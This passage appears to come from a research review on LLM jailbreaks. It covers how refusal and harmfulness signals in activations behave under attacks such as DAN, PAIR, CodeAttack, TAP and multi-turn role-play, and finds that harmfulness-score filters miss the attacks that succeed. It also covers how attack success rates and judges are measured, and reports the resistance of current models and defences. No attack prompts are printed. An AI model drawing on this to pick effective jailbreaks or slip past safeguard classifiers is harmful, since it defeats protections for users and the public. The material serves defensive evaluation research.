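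In some jailbreaks, the refusal signal was weak but the harmfulness signal remained strong. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal. It correctly classified 75% of persuasion attacks against the model Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safeguard classifier.

Other jailbreaks do weaken the harmfulness signal. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals in three kinds of successful attack. The DAN persona attack suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. PAIR, in which a second model rewords the request, suppressed the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal in place. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as computer code, suppressed both. The PAIR result is hard to reconcile with a simple account of refusal, because those prompts succeeded even though the refusal signal was active before the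 response began.

Chua and colleagues also measured the signals over the first 32 tokens of the response. With DAN and PAIR, both signals were strong again by then, but the model continued its harmful answer. With CodeAttack, the signals recovered less. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) similarly found that harm becomes easier to detect in the activations as a harmful response continues, though the signal is much clearer at markers the researchers insert into the response than at the words the model has generated. A model's activations may therefore contain information about harm that has little influence on its next word.

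If the problem is a weak link between the two signals, strengthening the link should help. Chua and colleagues trained models so that harmful requests and harmful responses would activate both signals together. The average success rate across four attacks fell by a factor of about 4.7 in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the models did not refuse more harmless requests. The training also included ordinary examples of refusals, so the stronger link may not account for the whole drop.

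### An audit of harmfulness scores

If a model's activations indicate whether a prompt is harmful before the model responds, a developer could use them to score prompts and block any that score too high. Researchers usually validate such scores by checking that harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (August 2026), Luo, Deng and colleagues asked whether a score that passes this check also identifies which attacks will succeed.

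They started with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from a public benchmark. Each request appeared once plain and once inside a "wrapper", fixed text that used a common jailbreak technique such as role-play, claimed authority or a research pretext. Harmless requests got the same wrappers as harmful ones, so detecting the wrapper alone would not produce good results. This gave 400 prompts in matched pairs.

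The score came from a classifier that the researchers had trained on 2,000 other prompts labelled safe or harmful. Its input was the model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on the others. A wrapper can move the place where attention is measured, so they inserted a short probe at a fixed point near the start of the prompt and measured it there. They generated the responses without the probe and used Llama Guard 3 to classify each one as harmful or not.

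On Llama 3.1 8B, the wrappers raised the number of harmful responses from 5 to 27 out of 100. They also made the harmful requests look safer. Luo and colleagues report this as an AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. The AUROC fell from 0.936 for plain requests to 0.803 for wrapped ones, so the score was still good at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

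They then compared the 27 wrapped attacks that succeeded with the 73 that failed. The failed attacks tended to have higher harmfulness scores, the opposite of what we would expect if higher scores meant more dangerous attacks. The AUROC was 0.220 (95% confidence interval 0.109 to 0.343), so the failed attack had the higher score in about 78% of the possible pairings of a successful attack with a failed one.

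The wrappers didn't cause this reversal, since the five plain requests that succeeded also tended to score lower than those that failed. The probe didn't cause it either, since a version of the measurement that inserted nothing gave an AUROC of 0.149. Three other internal measures gave values between 0.145 and 0.248. But the result varied between models, as the table shows for scores from each model's own activations.

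| Model | Harmful responses to plain requests | Harmful responses to wrapped requests | AUROC for successful against failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 of 100 | 27 of 100 | 0.220 |
| Mistral 7B | 68 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.470 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.078 |

Mistral's result is close to chance, and we can learn little about jailbreaks from it because the model answered most of the harmful requests without one. Luo and colleagues also tried seven stronger attacks on Llama, including GCG, PAIR and long runs of examples. Successful attacks again tended to score lower, with a pooled AUROC of 0.313, but the AUROC was near chance for PAIR and the long runs of examples.

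The reversal makes a filter much less useful than its validation results suggest. With a threshold that blocked 5.7% of harmless prompts, the filter stopped 31 of the 73 attacks that would have failed anyway, but only 4 of the 27 that would have succeeded. It still stopped about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as blocking 5.7% of prompts at random would have.

The activations did contain information about which attacks would succeed, but the original score missed the successful ones because it measured harmfulness. A classifier trained on attack success, using the same internal features, had an AUROC of 0.930 on the wrapped harmful requests and 0.875 on types of wrapper it had not seen in training.

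The evidence has several weaknesses. No person checked the labels, and the three automated judges agreed poorly, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. One judge counted about 30% of plain refusals as successful attacks, and the researchers left it out of their main conclusions. Of the other two, one agreed with only 14 of the 27 successes that Llama Guard counted, although the reversal was just as strong with its labels. Llama produced only 27 successes and Qwen only 10, so the exact figures are uncertain. The seven stronger attacks reused the same requests, so they provide much less evidence than seven independent tests would. All three models are small, and larger ones might behave differently.

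Luo and colleagues hypothesize that wrapping a request may weaken the features that signal harm and separately change whatever governs compliance. A simpler possibility is that a model refuses partly because its activations register harm, so it should answer the requests that register least. The low scores of successful attacks would then be a sign that recognizing harm contributes to refusal.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a jailbroken model typically recognises harm and complies anyway. It fits better with the attacks in which Chua and colleagues saw the harmfulness signal fall. But a successful attack can score lower than a failed one and still register as somewhat harmful, and a score based on attention may not measure the same thing as the directions that Zhao and colleagues studied. Models probably fail in both ways, sometimes not recognising the harm and sometimes recognising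 it but complying, in proportions that depend on the attack.

### Disapproval is a third thing

We can't tell from either signal whether a model disapproves of a request. A model disapproves of fraud, in the sense relevant to ethical propensities, if it tends to choose against fraud or judge it wrong, including when nobody has asked for help with it. The experiments on activations used requests that other people had labelled harmful or harmless. A model could separate the two groups by how dangerous the requests are, or by how closely they resemble the ones that developers train models to refuse, without having any consistent preference about fraud.

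A refusal that cites ethics is not much better as evidence. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified how models refuse. Qwen3-32B gave ethical grounds in 75% of its refusals, and in 83% when it reasoned before answering. Other models did not show the same shift, which suggests that the differences come from how developers trained each model. The tone also varied. Qwen3-8B apologised in 14% of its refusals and Qwen3-32B in 61%, a gap that is unlikely to reflect a difference in regret.

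Ethical judgments may have more influence in models that write out their reasoning before answering. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, using 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. When they pushed its activations towards compliance but kept its original reasoning, it complied with 39% of the requests. When they applied the same push but let it write new reasoning, it complied with 94%. The original reasoning was therefore helping to sustain the refusals.

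In the examples Yang and colleagues read, the original reasoning stressed ethical objections and the new reasoning left them out. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing that a model's disapproval contributes to its refusals. But the researchers studied only one model, and they did not check how consistent the pattern was or whether removing the ethical passages alone would have made the model comply.

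Distinguishing between recognition, refusal and disapproval affects how to test whether a model's ethics predict its vulnerability to jailbreaks. One version of the hypothesis is that a model is most vulnerable on the subjects it judges most leniently. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. If a model does treat fraud more lightly than violence, the difference is therefore more likely to appear in how it assesses the request than in its refusal mechanism.

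Zhao and colleagues retrained models to accept harmful requests and found that the harmfulness signal hardly changed, so the models could still tell which requests were harmful even though they no longer refused them. A model that stops refusing has therefore not necessarily changed its ethics, and researchers have to measure its ethical choices separately.

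## How harmful output is measured

Researchers testing whether a model's ethics predict its vulnerability to jailbreaks nearly always measure vulnerability by the attack success rate (ASR). The same model can score anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on how they run the test and judge the responses.

### Attack success rate

Suppose a test has n harmful requests and the attacker gets up to K responses to each. For each request, let S be 1 if the judge finds at least one of the responses harmful, and 0 if it finds none. Then, in the version given by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*,

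ASR = (S₁ + S₂ + ... + Sₙ) / n.

If an attacker gets ten responses to each of 50 requests, and 30 of the requests yield one harmful response each, the attack success rate (ASR) is 60% when measured as the share of requests that yield at least one harmful response. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) instead defines ASR as the share of responses that are harmful, which would make it 6% (30 of 500).

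An ASR means little unless the researchers fix and report six things:

- The requests. A set that includes mild or ambiguous requests gives a high rate on almost any model.
- The attack and its settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found gaps of 18 to 33 percentage points between an attack's best single configuration and all its tested configurations taken together.
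- The number of tries. Each additional response is another chance to succeed.
- The sampling settings. The main one is temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into picking each token.
- The judge.
- The threshold above which a response counts as harmful, if the judge gives a score.

### What judges look for

The simplest judge is a keyword judge, which counts a response as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list, such as "I cannot". This takes almost no compute, but it only detects the absence of a refusal.

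A model judge reads the request and the response and decides whether the tested model complied. Some judges are classifiers trained for this task, and others are ordinary chat models with grading instructions. Most output a yes or no, or a score that researchers convert to yes or no.

Graded rubrics break the decision into parts. With StrongREJECT, a benchmark from 2024, the judge decides whether a response is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. If r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c are the two ratings, the score is

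(1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8.

A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer with the lowest ratings for specificity and convincingness. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625. Nguyen and colleagues set the threshold for a successful attack at 0.5, so this answer would count as a success.

The AILuminate jailbreak benchmark, from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives each response two scores from 0 to 2. "Enablement" measures how much the response helps someone do harm, and "legitimization" measures whether it treats the harm as acceptable. For most subjects, a 2 on either makes the response a violation, so a response that condemns fraud but explains how to commit it is a violation, as is one that praises fraud without explaining anything. A study that correlated a model's answers to an ethics questionnaire with its AILuminate violations might therefore find a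 link partly because both measure approval of wrongdoing.

### One set of responses, three rates

Suppose an attacker makes 100 requests for help with accounting fraud and gets one response to each. Three judges each assess all 100 responses. The table shows which responses each judge counts as successful attacks.

| Kind of response | Number | Keyword judge | Yes-or-no model judge | Graded rubric |
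|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses and gives no help | 50 | No | No | No |
| Doesn't refuse, but repeats the request or wanders off the subject | 20 | Yes | No | No |
| Goes along with the request, but gives only vague advice | 12 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gives usable help | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apologises, then gives usable help | 8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attack success rate | | 42% | 30% | 18% |

All three judges applied their own rules correctly. Their results differ because a model can avoid refusing without giving usable help. The keyword judge gives the highest rate, but it misses 8 of the 18 responses that would help a fraudster.

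Real tests show similar gaps. In *Expected Harm*, Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026) sent a small Llama model plain requests from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. By the usual standard, 28% succeeded, but a judge that looked for specific, actionable information found it in 5% of responses. On requests from another benchmark, HarmBench, 0% succeeded by the usual standard, but the same judge found such information in 36% of responses.

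Usable help matters more to potential victims, but it depends on a model's capability as well as its willingness. *HarmProfile*, a collection of harmful outputs from leading models, reports that these outputs become more harmful and more varied as models become more capable.

Compliance may be a better measure for a study of ethics. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people label a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions it gave would fail in practice.

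### How often judges are wrong

Judges also make mistakes by their own standards. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on the same 596 responses. The human labels imply an attack success rate of about 45%. Gao's error figures imply that HarmBench's trained classifier would report about 53%, and three small chat models about 36%, 8% and 3%. The classifier caught 97% of the harmful responses, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was harmless. The worst chat model caught 6% of the harmful responses. Gao did not tune the chat models' instructions, and larger models would probably do better.

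Schwinn and colleagues collected 6,642 human labels for responses to plain requests and several kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the four judges they tested often did little better than guessing. For one judge on Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. These results probably exaggerate how unreliable judges are in ordinary use, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged. That left out most plain refusals, which are easy to classify.

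These mistakes favour attacks that make many tries. The repeated-tries attack in the study generated up to 10,000 responses per request, and the judge could mistake any harmless one for a harmful one. In one comparison, this attack had the highest ASR before Schwinn and colleagues corrected for these mistakes and the lowest afterwards.

A judge can also be less accurate on some subjects than others. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked a set of three automated judges against human labels for 600 jailbreak attempts. The judges matched the human labels 89.0% of the time and wrongly flagged only 2.3% of failed attempts. But they missed 33% of the successful jailbreaks about biology, compared with 11.4% of those about cyberattacks. A model could therefore look more resistant to biology jailbreaks than it is, which would distort any test of whether models are most vulnerable on the subjects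 they treat most leniently.

### The main benchmarks

A benchmark supplies a fixed set of harmful requests and usually a way to judge the responses. On most benchmarks, a higher score means a less safe model, but AILuminate also reports measures where a higher score means a safer one.

| Benchmark | Harmful requests | Original way of judging | What a higher score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (2023) | 520 | Keyword list | Less safe |
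| HarmBench (2024) | 400 in the test set | Trained classifier | Less safe |
| JailbreakBench (2024) | 100 | Yes-or-no model judge | Less safe |
| StrongREJECT (2024) | 313 | Graded rubric | Less safe |
| AILuminate jailbreak benchmark 1.0 (2026) | 264 | Two-part rubric, applied by several models | Safer for the safe-response rate and the grade, less safe for the Resilience Gap |

Researchers still use the four older benchmarks in 2026, often in modified form. AdvBench's main weakness is repetition. Golchin and Wetter found in *Intent Laundering* (2026) that more than 45% of its requests were nearly identical to another request in the set. A model that refuses one request will probably refuse a near-copy, so AdvBench provides much less information than its size suggests. Nguyen and colleagues used a 50-request subset of AdvBench that earlier researchers had selected to avoid duplicates.

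HarmBench's developers wanted a standard way to compare automated attacks. Schwinn and colleagues took a sample of 100 HarmBench requests, selected the 41 on which judges agreed best with people, and called the result ReliableBench. This raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%, but it tends to exclude harms that are difficult to judge, which may include subtle propaganda.

JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests, according to *ALTSTEER* (2026), and requires researchers to publish their attack prompts. This lets others check the results, but it also lets developers train their models on the prompts. JBDistill, a newer method, generates fresh prompts to avoid this problem, and MLCommons keeps its attacks secret. Researchers using StrongREJECT often give its rubric to a newer judge model, but the original accuracy checks don't apply to the new judge.

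MLCommons released version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2025 and added a new classification of attacks in February 2026. Version 1.0, from October 2026, has 24 requests for each of 11 subjects, such as hate and indiscriminate weapons. To choose them, the developers tested a larger set on 12 models. They kept requests that at least two models had answered unsafely, then favoured those that most models had handled safely. This suits a jailbreak test, which needs requests that models normally refuse but are able to answer.

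Each system receives every request both with and without an attack. Its Resilience Gap is its safe-response rate without an attack minus its rate with one. The two invented models in the first section have ASRs of 60% and 50% but Resilience Gaps of 20 and 50 points, so the two measures rank them in opposite orders.

The two measures can also rank subjects differently. In the AILuminate results for eight open models, violent crime had the largest Resilience Gap of the 11 subjects but only the ninth-highest rate of unsafe responses under attack. The choice of measure could therefore affect whether models appear most vulnerable on the subjects they judge leniently.

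AILuminate grades systems from Poor to Excellent. Excellent requires an unsafe-response rate of at most 0.1%, and the other grades depend on how a system compares with a reference system. For example, a system that produces three times as many unsafe responses as the reference is graded Poor. MLCommons plans more human labels, a better judge and wider coverage of attacks for version 1.1.

### Refusing too much

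A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate (ASR) of zero but would be useless. Researchers therefore need to report the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, alongside the ASR. Suppose two defences each cut a bookkeeping model's ASR from 40% to 10%. They are equally good by ASR alone, but one raises the over-refusal rate from 2% to 3%, while the other raises it to 35% because the model now refuses almost any request that mentions an invoice.

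The harmless requests should resemble harmful ones, or the test will be too easy. A question about how auditors spot false invoices would be a good choice. Some of the harmless requests should also use jailbreak techniques, because developers can train a model to refuse any request that looks like a jailbreak, even a harmless one.

Maple and colleagues suggest this as one reason why three of their eight systems gave fewer unsafe responses when attacked than when not attacked. The systems may also have failed to understand the altered requests, or the judge may have misread the responses. Putting the same wrappers around harmful and harmless requests, as Luo and colleagues do, would show whether a model was reacting to the wrapper or to the harmful content.

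Over-refusal could also create a misleading link between ethics and robustness. A model trained to be cautious about everything may choose the safest answers on an ethics questionnaire and refuse most jailbreaks.

### When two rates can be compared

An October 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues shows how much the measurement method can affect a comparison. They tested eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B) with 50 AdvBench requests. They judged the responses with a keyword list, a trained classifier, and the model Qwen3 30B using StrongREJECT's rubric.

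Translating requests into rare languages had the highest average attack success rate (ASR) under the keyword judge, at 96.0%, and the lowest under the rubric, at 2.7%. The researchers reviewed 50 of Vicuna's responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The classifier was more lenient than the rubric on some attacks and stricter on others. It scored translation at 62.7% and DeepInception, a fiction-based attack, at 0%, while the rubric put DeepInception at 37.3%.

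Another ranking reversed when the number of responses allowed per request changed. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewords the request succeeded 64% of the time by the rubric with up to 25 responses per request, while DeepInception succeeded 32% of the time with one. When each could use up to five, the rewording attack's success rate fell to 16% and DeepInception's rose to 66%. The researchers also reduced the number of separate searches the rewording attack could run, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

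Nguyen and colleagues then sent Llama 2 each plain request 100 times. With one response per request, the keyword judge had counted no successes. With 100, the ASR was 100% according to the keyword judge, 80% according to the classifier and 50% according to the rubric. An informal reading of the responses gave an ASR of about 42%. The exact numbers may be unreliable because Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment or validate their judges, and Qwen3 30B helped produce two of the attacks it judged.

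Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two ASRs are comparable if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. They give the example of a 2023 study that reported an ASR of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG on the same model. The study used the best of 392 responses per request for its own method, but a single response for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

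They also sent Llama 2 7B the 160 test questions from Chu and colleagues' study of 17 jailbreaks, but without any jailbreak. With 50 responses per question at a high temperature, the ASR was 83%. The best jailbreak in the original study reached 88% with about the same number of tries, although the two studies used different judges. A sophisticated attack may therefore work little better than asking the same question repeatedly.

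Accurate measurement also requires requests that are actually harmful. Many of Chu and colleagues' "forbidden" questions are not harmful, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. This may help explain why Llama 3 answered so many of them without a jailbreak.

The judge matters too. If p is the true share of harmful responses, the ASR we should expect from one response per request is

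(share of harmful responses the judge catches) × p + (share of harmless responses it wrongly flags) × (1 − p).

Suppose two models both give harmful responses to half of all requests. For model A, the judge flags 76% of the harmful responses and 16% of the harmless ones, so the expected ASR is 46%. For model B, it flags 90% and 30%, so the expected ASR is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, but B looks much more vulnerable. Correlating ethical propensities with ASRs across many models therefore requires knowing the judge's error rates for each model.

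Applying the formula to the AILuminate results also reveals a problem. On 859 human-labelled responses, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. With those error rates, it would flag about 38% of the responses from even a perfectly safe model. But the overall unsafe rate in the benchmark was only 18.65% under attack. The judge must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of the safe responses in the benchmark, so we don't know its true error rates there. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise.

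### Weighting harm by how likely it is

An ASR gives the same weight to help with a false invoice as to help with a nerve agent. In February 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed a different measure:

Expected Harm = severity × probability that the user carries out the harm, given the response.

Expected Harm multiplies the severity of a request by the probability that someone will carry it out. gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, rated each request's severity and its execution cost, which includes the money, expertise and equipment that a person would need. The probability was then inferred from the execution cost, assuming that people are less likely to carry out requests with a higher execution cost. If a false invoice has a severity of 2 and a 30% chance of being used, its Expected Harm is 0.6. A nerve agent with a severity of 5 and a 0.1% chance scores 0.005.

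Chen and colleagues found that models refused most often when the requested harm was least likely to be carried out. Among requests with a severity of 3, one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models complied with 34.4% of those that were easiest to carry out and none of the hardest. Harms in benchmarks are also harder to carry out than those in real conversations. The average difficulty was 2.1 for both AdvBench and HarmBench, but 1.35 and 1.13 for harmful requests in two large collections of real chats. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes weighting each failure rate by how common that kind of harm is in actual use.

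Expected Harm uses a five-point severity scale, so a catastrophe can count for at most five times as much as a minor harm, although it might kill thousands of people. A scale based on the number of victims could easily rank the nerve agent above the invoice. The measure also doesn't account for what would have happened without the model. Someone planning a stabbing hardly needs advice, but expert help could make a difficult attack feasible, so developers may have good reason to refuse requests for help with difficult attacks most firmly.

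The proposal is still useful for choosing which requests to test. Ethics questionnaires mostly ask about misconduct that takes little effort, such as falsifying time records, and Chen and colleagues found refusals weakest for this kind of misconduct. A benchmark mostly about elaborate crimes could miss a link between ethical propensities and harmful output that exists for everyday wrongdoing.

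## How well current models resist

In late 2026, the leading closed models decline or redirect nearly all plainly worded harmful requests and resist most automated attacks, though attackers still sometimes succeed. Many small open models comply with harmful requests without any attack.

### Claude with and without an attack

Anthropic tests its Claude models on plain harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports that the model gave a harmful response 5.33% of the time when nothing preceded the request and 0.47% of the time on the claude.ai website. Both tests used the same weights and excluded Anthropic's safeguard classifiers. The difference came from the system prompt, standing instructions that a company places before the user's first message.

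The higher figure partly reflects strict grading. Fable 5.1 did worse than Anthropic's previous release mainly on questions about illegal drugs. It tended to refuse the explicit request and then add practical detail meant to reduce harm, and Anthropic counted many of these answers as harmful even when they discouraged drug use. The model gave harmful responses to only 0.10% of plain requests about child safety.

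Fable 5.1 did less well in long conversations, in which another Claude model played a user who gradually steered the discussion towards something harmful. Without a system prompt, it behaved appropriately throughout 84% of the conversations about child safety and 60% of those about suicide and self-harm. With the claude.ai system prompt, the figures were 100% and 94%.

The largest independent test of how often models produce harmful output under attack is Franco (2026), *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Franco attacked three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the response harmful. Each Claude model faced both TAP, the automated search, with up to three rounds of revision per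 request, and a single persuasive rewording with no retries. The table shows Franco's results beside Anthropic's for plain requests.

| Share of responses judged harmful | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no system prompt, one try | – | 3.06% | 5.33% |
| Plain request on claude.ai, one try | – | 0.46% | 0.47% |
| Persuasion, one try | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| TAP, up to three rounds | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
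| Persuasion, counting only attempts that drew a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| TAP, counting only attempts that drew a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

We can't subtract the rates for plain requests from the rates under attack, because Anthropic and Franco used different requests and different standards of harm. For example, Fable 5 has a lower rate under persuasion than for plain requests without a system prompt, but persuasion is unlikely to have made the model safer.

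The last two rows matter because the models often returned nothing. Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0% of the attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to 56.1%. Excluding empty responses removes most of Fable 5's advantage against TAP. Its advantage against persuasion remains, which is more interesting for the study of ethical propensities.

The size of that difference is uncertain. Franco attacked Fable 5.1 some months after the other two and used a newer attacker model, which may have written more persuasive prompts. The ranking also depends on how many of the five judges must agree. If one vote is enough, Opus 4.8 is the most vulnerable, at 10.39% against 9.91% for Fable 5.1. If the vote must be unanimous, Opus 4.8 falls to 1.37% and Fable 5.1 to 4.11%. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule. The judges saw only responses that a faster automated scorer had already flagged, so the true rates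 could be higher.

Older kinds of attack rarely work on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. Franco made about 47,000 attempts on each model with fixed disguises such as encodings, ciphers and stock role-play prompts. The attempts succeeded 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Base64 encoding alone had worked about half the time on GPT-4.

The three models also failed on different subjects, which a single ASR for each model does not show. Opus 4.8 was weakest on phishing and ransomware (26.7%). Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation (45.6%) and also did badly on white-collar crime (31.7%). Fable 5 was the most robust overall but the worst of the three on misinformation (21.7%).

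### OpenAI's figures and the number of tries

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that gap may arise because the older models were bound to do badly on these prompts. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that attacker models wrote the fixed set of jailbreaks specifically to get past older GPT models. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker kept out of training, to check that Astra had not simply learned to recognise one attacker's style.

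OpenAI also runs a harder test, in which an attacker holds a conversation and adapts to the model's answers. With a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of passing is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If attempts were independent, a model that resists 99% of them would withstand 10 in a row about 90% of the time, but 100 in a row only about 37% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from failures and some requests are easier than others. But this calculation shows why a determined attacker can usually succeed against the model alone even if it refuses 91.5% of single prompts. Astra did better than its predecessors on this test too.

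### A case from medical ethics

A model can avoid harmful answers to almost all plain questions and still give them nearly every time under attack. *Ethical Risks in Deploying Large Language Models* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, January 2026) tested seven models on eight subjects in medical ethics, including organ trading, medical bribery and commercial surrogacy. The models were first asked about each subject directly, and they gave harmful answers close to 0% of the time. GPT-4.1 tended to refuse outright, while the others generally explained the ethical and legal problems and tried to dissuade the user.

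The researchers then wrote three scenarios for each subject, each with one scripted conversation in which the user claimed a professional role and led up to the harmful question over at least two turns. Each model therefore faced 24 attacks. The researchers judged 138 of the 168 final responses harmful, an ASR of 82.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest ASR, at 38%, followed by GPT-5 at 63%. The other five models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and Doubao) had ASRs between 96% and 100%.

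These numbers are rough. The rates for the individual models average about 85%, so at least one of the published figures is slightly off. The scoring scale also counts a response as harmful if it gives only general information with a warning attached. The rate is 72.6% if we count only responses with specific, usable details. Some of the subjects, such as commercial surrogacy, are illegal in China but not everywhere, so a model that follows another country's norms could be marked as failing.

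The models' answers to plain questions did not predict their results under attack. All seven models scored about the same on the plain questions, but under attack one failed on 38% of the scenarios and another on 100%. Several of the models that failed every time had objected on ethical grounds when asked directly.

Huang and colleagues also ran a control test on bomb-making, and the models resisted those attacks better. They suggest that training includes many clear examples of bomb-making requests but only scattered and inconsistent examples about medical ethics. If so, this is a case of mismatched generalisation, and the models are weaker on medical ethics because their training covers it poorly, not because they take a milder view of organ trading.

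### Closed and open-weight models

Small open-weight models are much weaker. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 59 of them, with up to 5 billion weights, on 70 harmful questions. Without any attack, 22 of the models answered over half of the questions. Under attack, 36 had an average attack success rate (ASR) above 40%. The attacks ranged from fixed human-written prompts to searches that used the model's own gradients, so the number of tries varied a good deal. Google's Gemma models and Microsoft's Phi-3 models did comparatively well.

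Small models need so little computing power that they can run on a phone or in a car, where they usually lack the filters that a company can put around a model on its own servers. The developer also can't see the requests or cut off a user who keeps trying to jailbreak the model.

Wang and colleagues found that robustness was more closely related to training details than to model size. Models trained on a larger corpus resisted simple attacks better but did no better against advanced ones. These are correlations across models that differ in many ways, so they don't show what would happen if a developer changed one detail.

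Larger open models also vary in how well they resist jailbreaks. The eight open systems in the AILuminate benchmark gave unsafe responses to nearly a fifth of attacks. In the medical-ethics test, the open models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B failed every time, but so did the closed models GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's resistance seems to depend more on how much its developer invested in robustness than on whether its weights are public. But anyone who downloads open weights can run the model without filters or retrain it to stop refusing.

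### What each defence adds

Developers combine several defences, and they seldom publish the effect of one on its own.

In preference training, a developer takes pairs of answers to the same request and adjusts the model's weights to make the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Whether this makes the model safer depends on the pairs. If the better answer to a harmful request is always a refusal, the model learns to refuse. But most pairs in a typical collection concern ordinary requests, where the more helpful answer is preferred, and this may push the model towards complying. Wang and colleagues compared small models trained only on example answers with versions that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training. In most cases, the models trained only on example answers were 10–40% more robust.

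Adversarial training adds jailbreaks to the training data, each paired with a safe response. OpenAI credits this kind of training for Astra's high refusal rates. It is less clear how well the gains carry over to new attacks. In the small models, adversarial training helped against attacks like those in training but did little against gradual escalation over several turns. OpenAI, however, reports that Astra improved even against multi-turn attackers that differed greatly from those used in training. A frontier developer can train on far more varied attacks, which may explain the difference.

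Developers can also train a model to reason about its policy before it answers. The model writes a chain of thought about what the user wants and which rules apply, and the training rewards final answers that follow the rules. Developers hope that a model that has learned the reasons for a rule will apply it to requests unlike any in its training data. OpenAI says that this reasoning helps its models follow its policies and resist attempts to get around them, though the jump from 59% to 91.5% reflects every change between the two models, not just the reasoning. This takes more computation, because the model generates the reasoning for harmless requests as well.

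Instead of refusing outright, a model can give whatever help is harmless, such as explaining how auditors detect false invoices, and withhold the rest. OpenAI therefore grades its models on whether the response is safe rather than whether it is a refusal. By this measure, Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and refused fewer legitimate ones.

A partial answer can contain too much, as Fable 5.1's answers about drugs did. Franco read a sample of successful persuasion attacks on the same model and found something similar. About a fifth of the responses began by refusing or taking an educational tone, then supplied what the attacker wanted.

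Some developers train on a model's internal representations instead of its words, adjusting the weights so that harmful content produces a pattern of activations that leads to refusal. For example, the training by Chua and colleagues tied the harmfulness and refusal signals together, which cut the attack success rate sharply without raising over-refusal. This approach requires access to the weights but adds no computation when the model runs.

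The system prompt is the easiest defence to add because it needs no training. On claude.ai it cut Fable 5.1's rate of harmful responses to plain requests by a factor of about eleven, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 0.34%. This defence depends on the model following instructions well. Wang and colleagues tested defences that alter the prompt on small models and got inconsistent results across models and attacks.

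### Safeguard classifiers and what they block

Newer safeguard classifiers read the main model's activations as well as the user's message and the response. If a classifier's score exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the exchange or hands it to a weaker model. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also more harmless requests.

In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype defense withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly any harmful request. But it refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computation. An updated version was about as robust in automated tests, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38%, and increased computation moderately.

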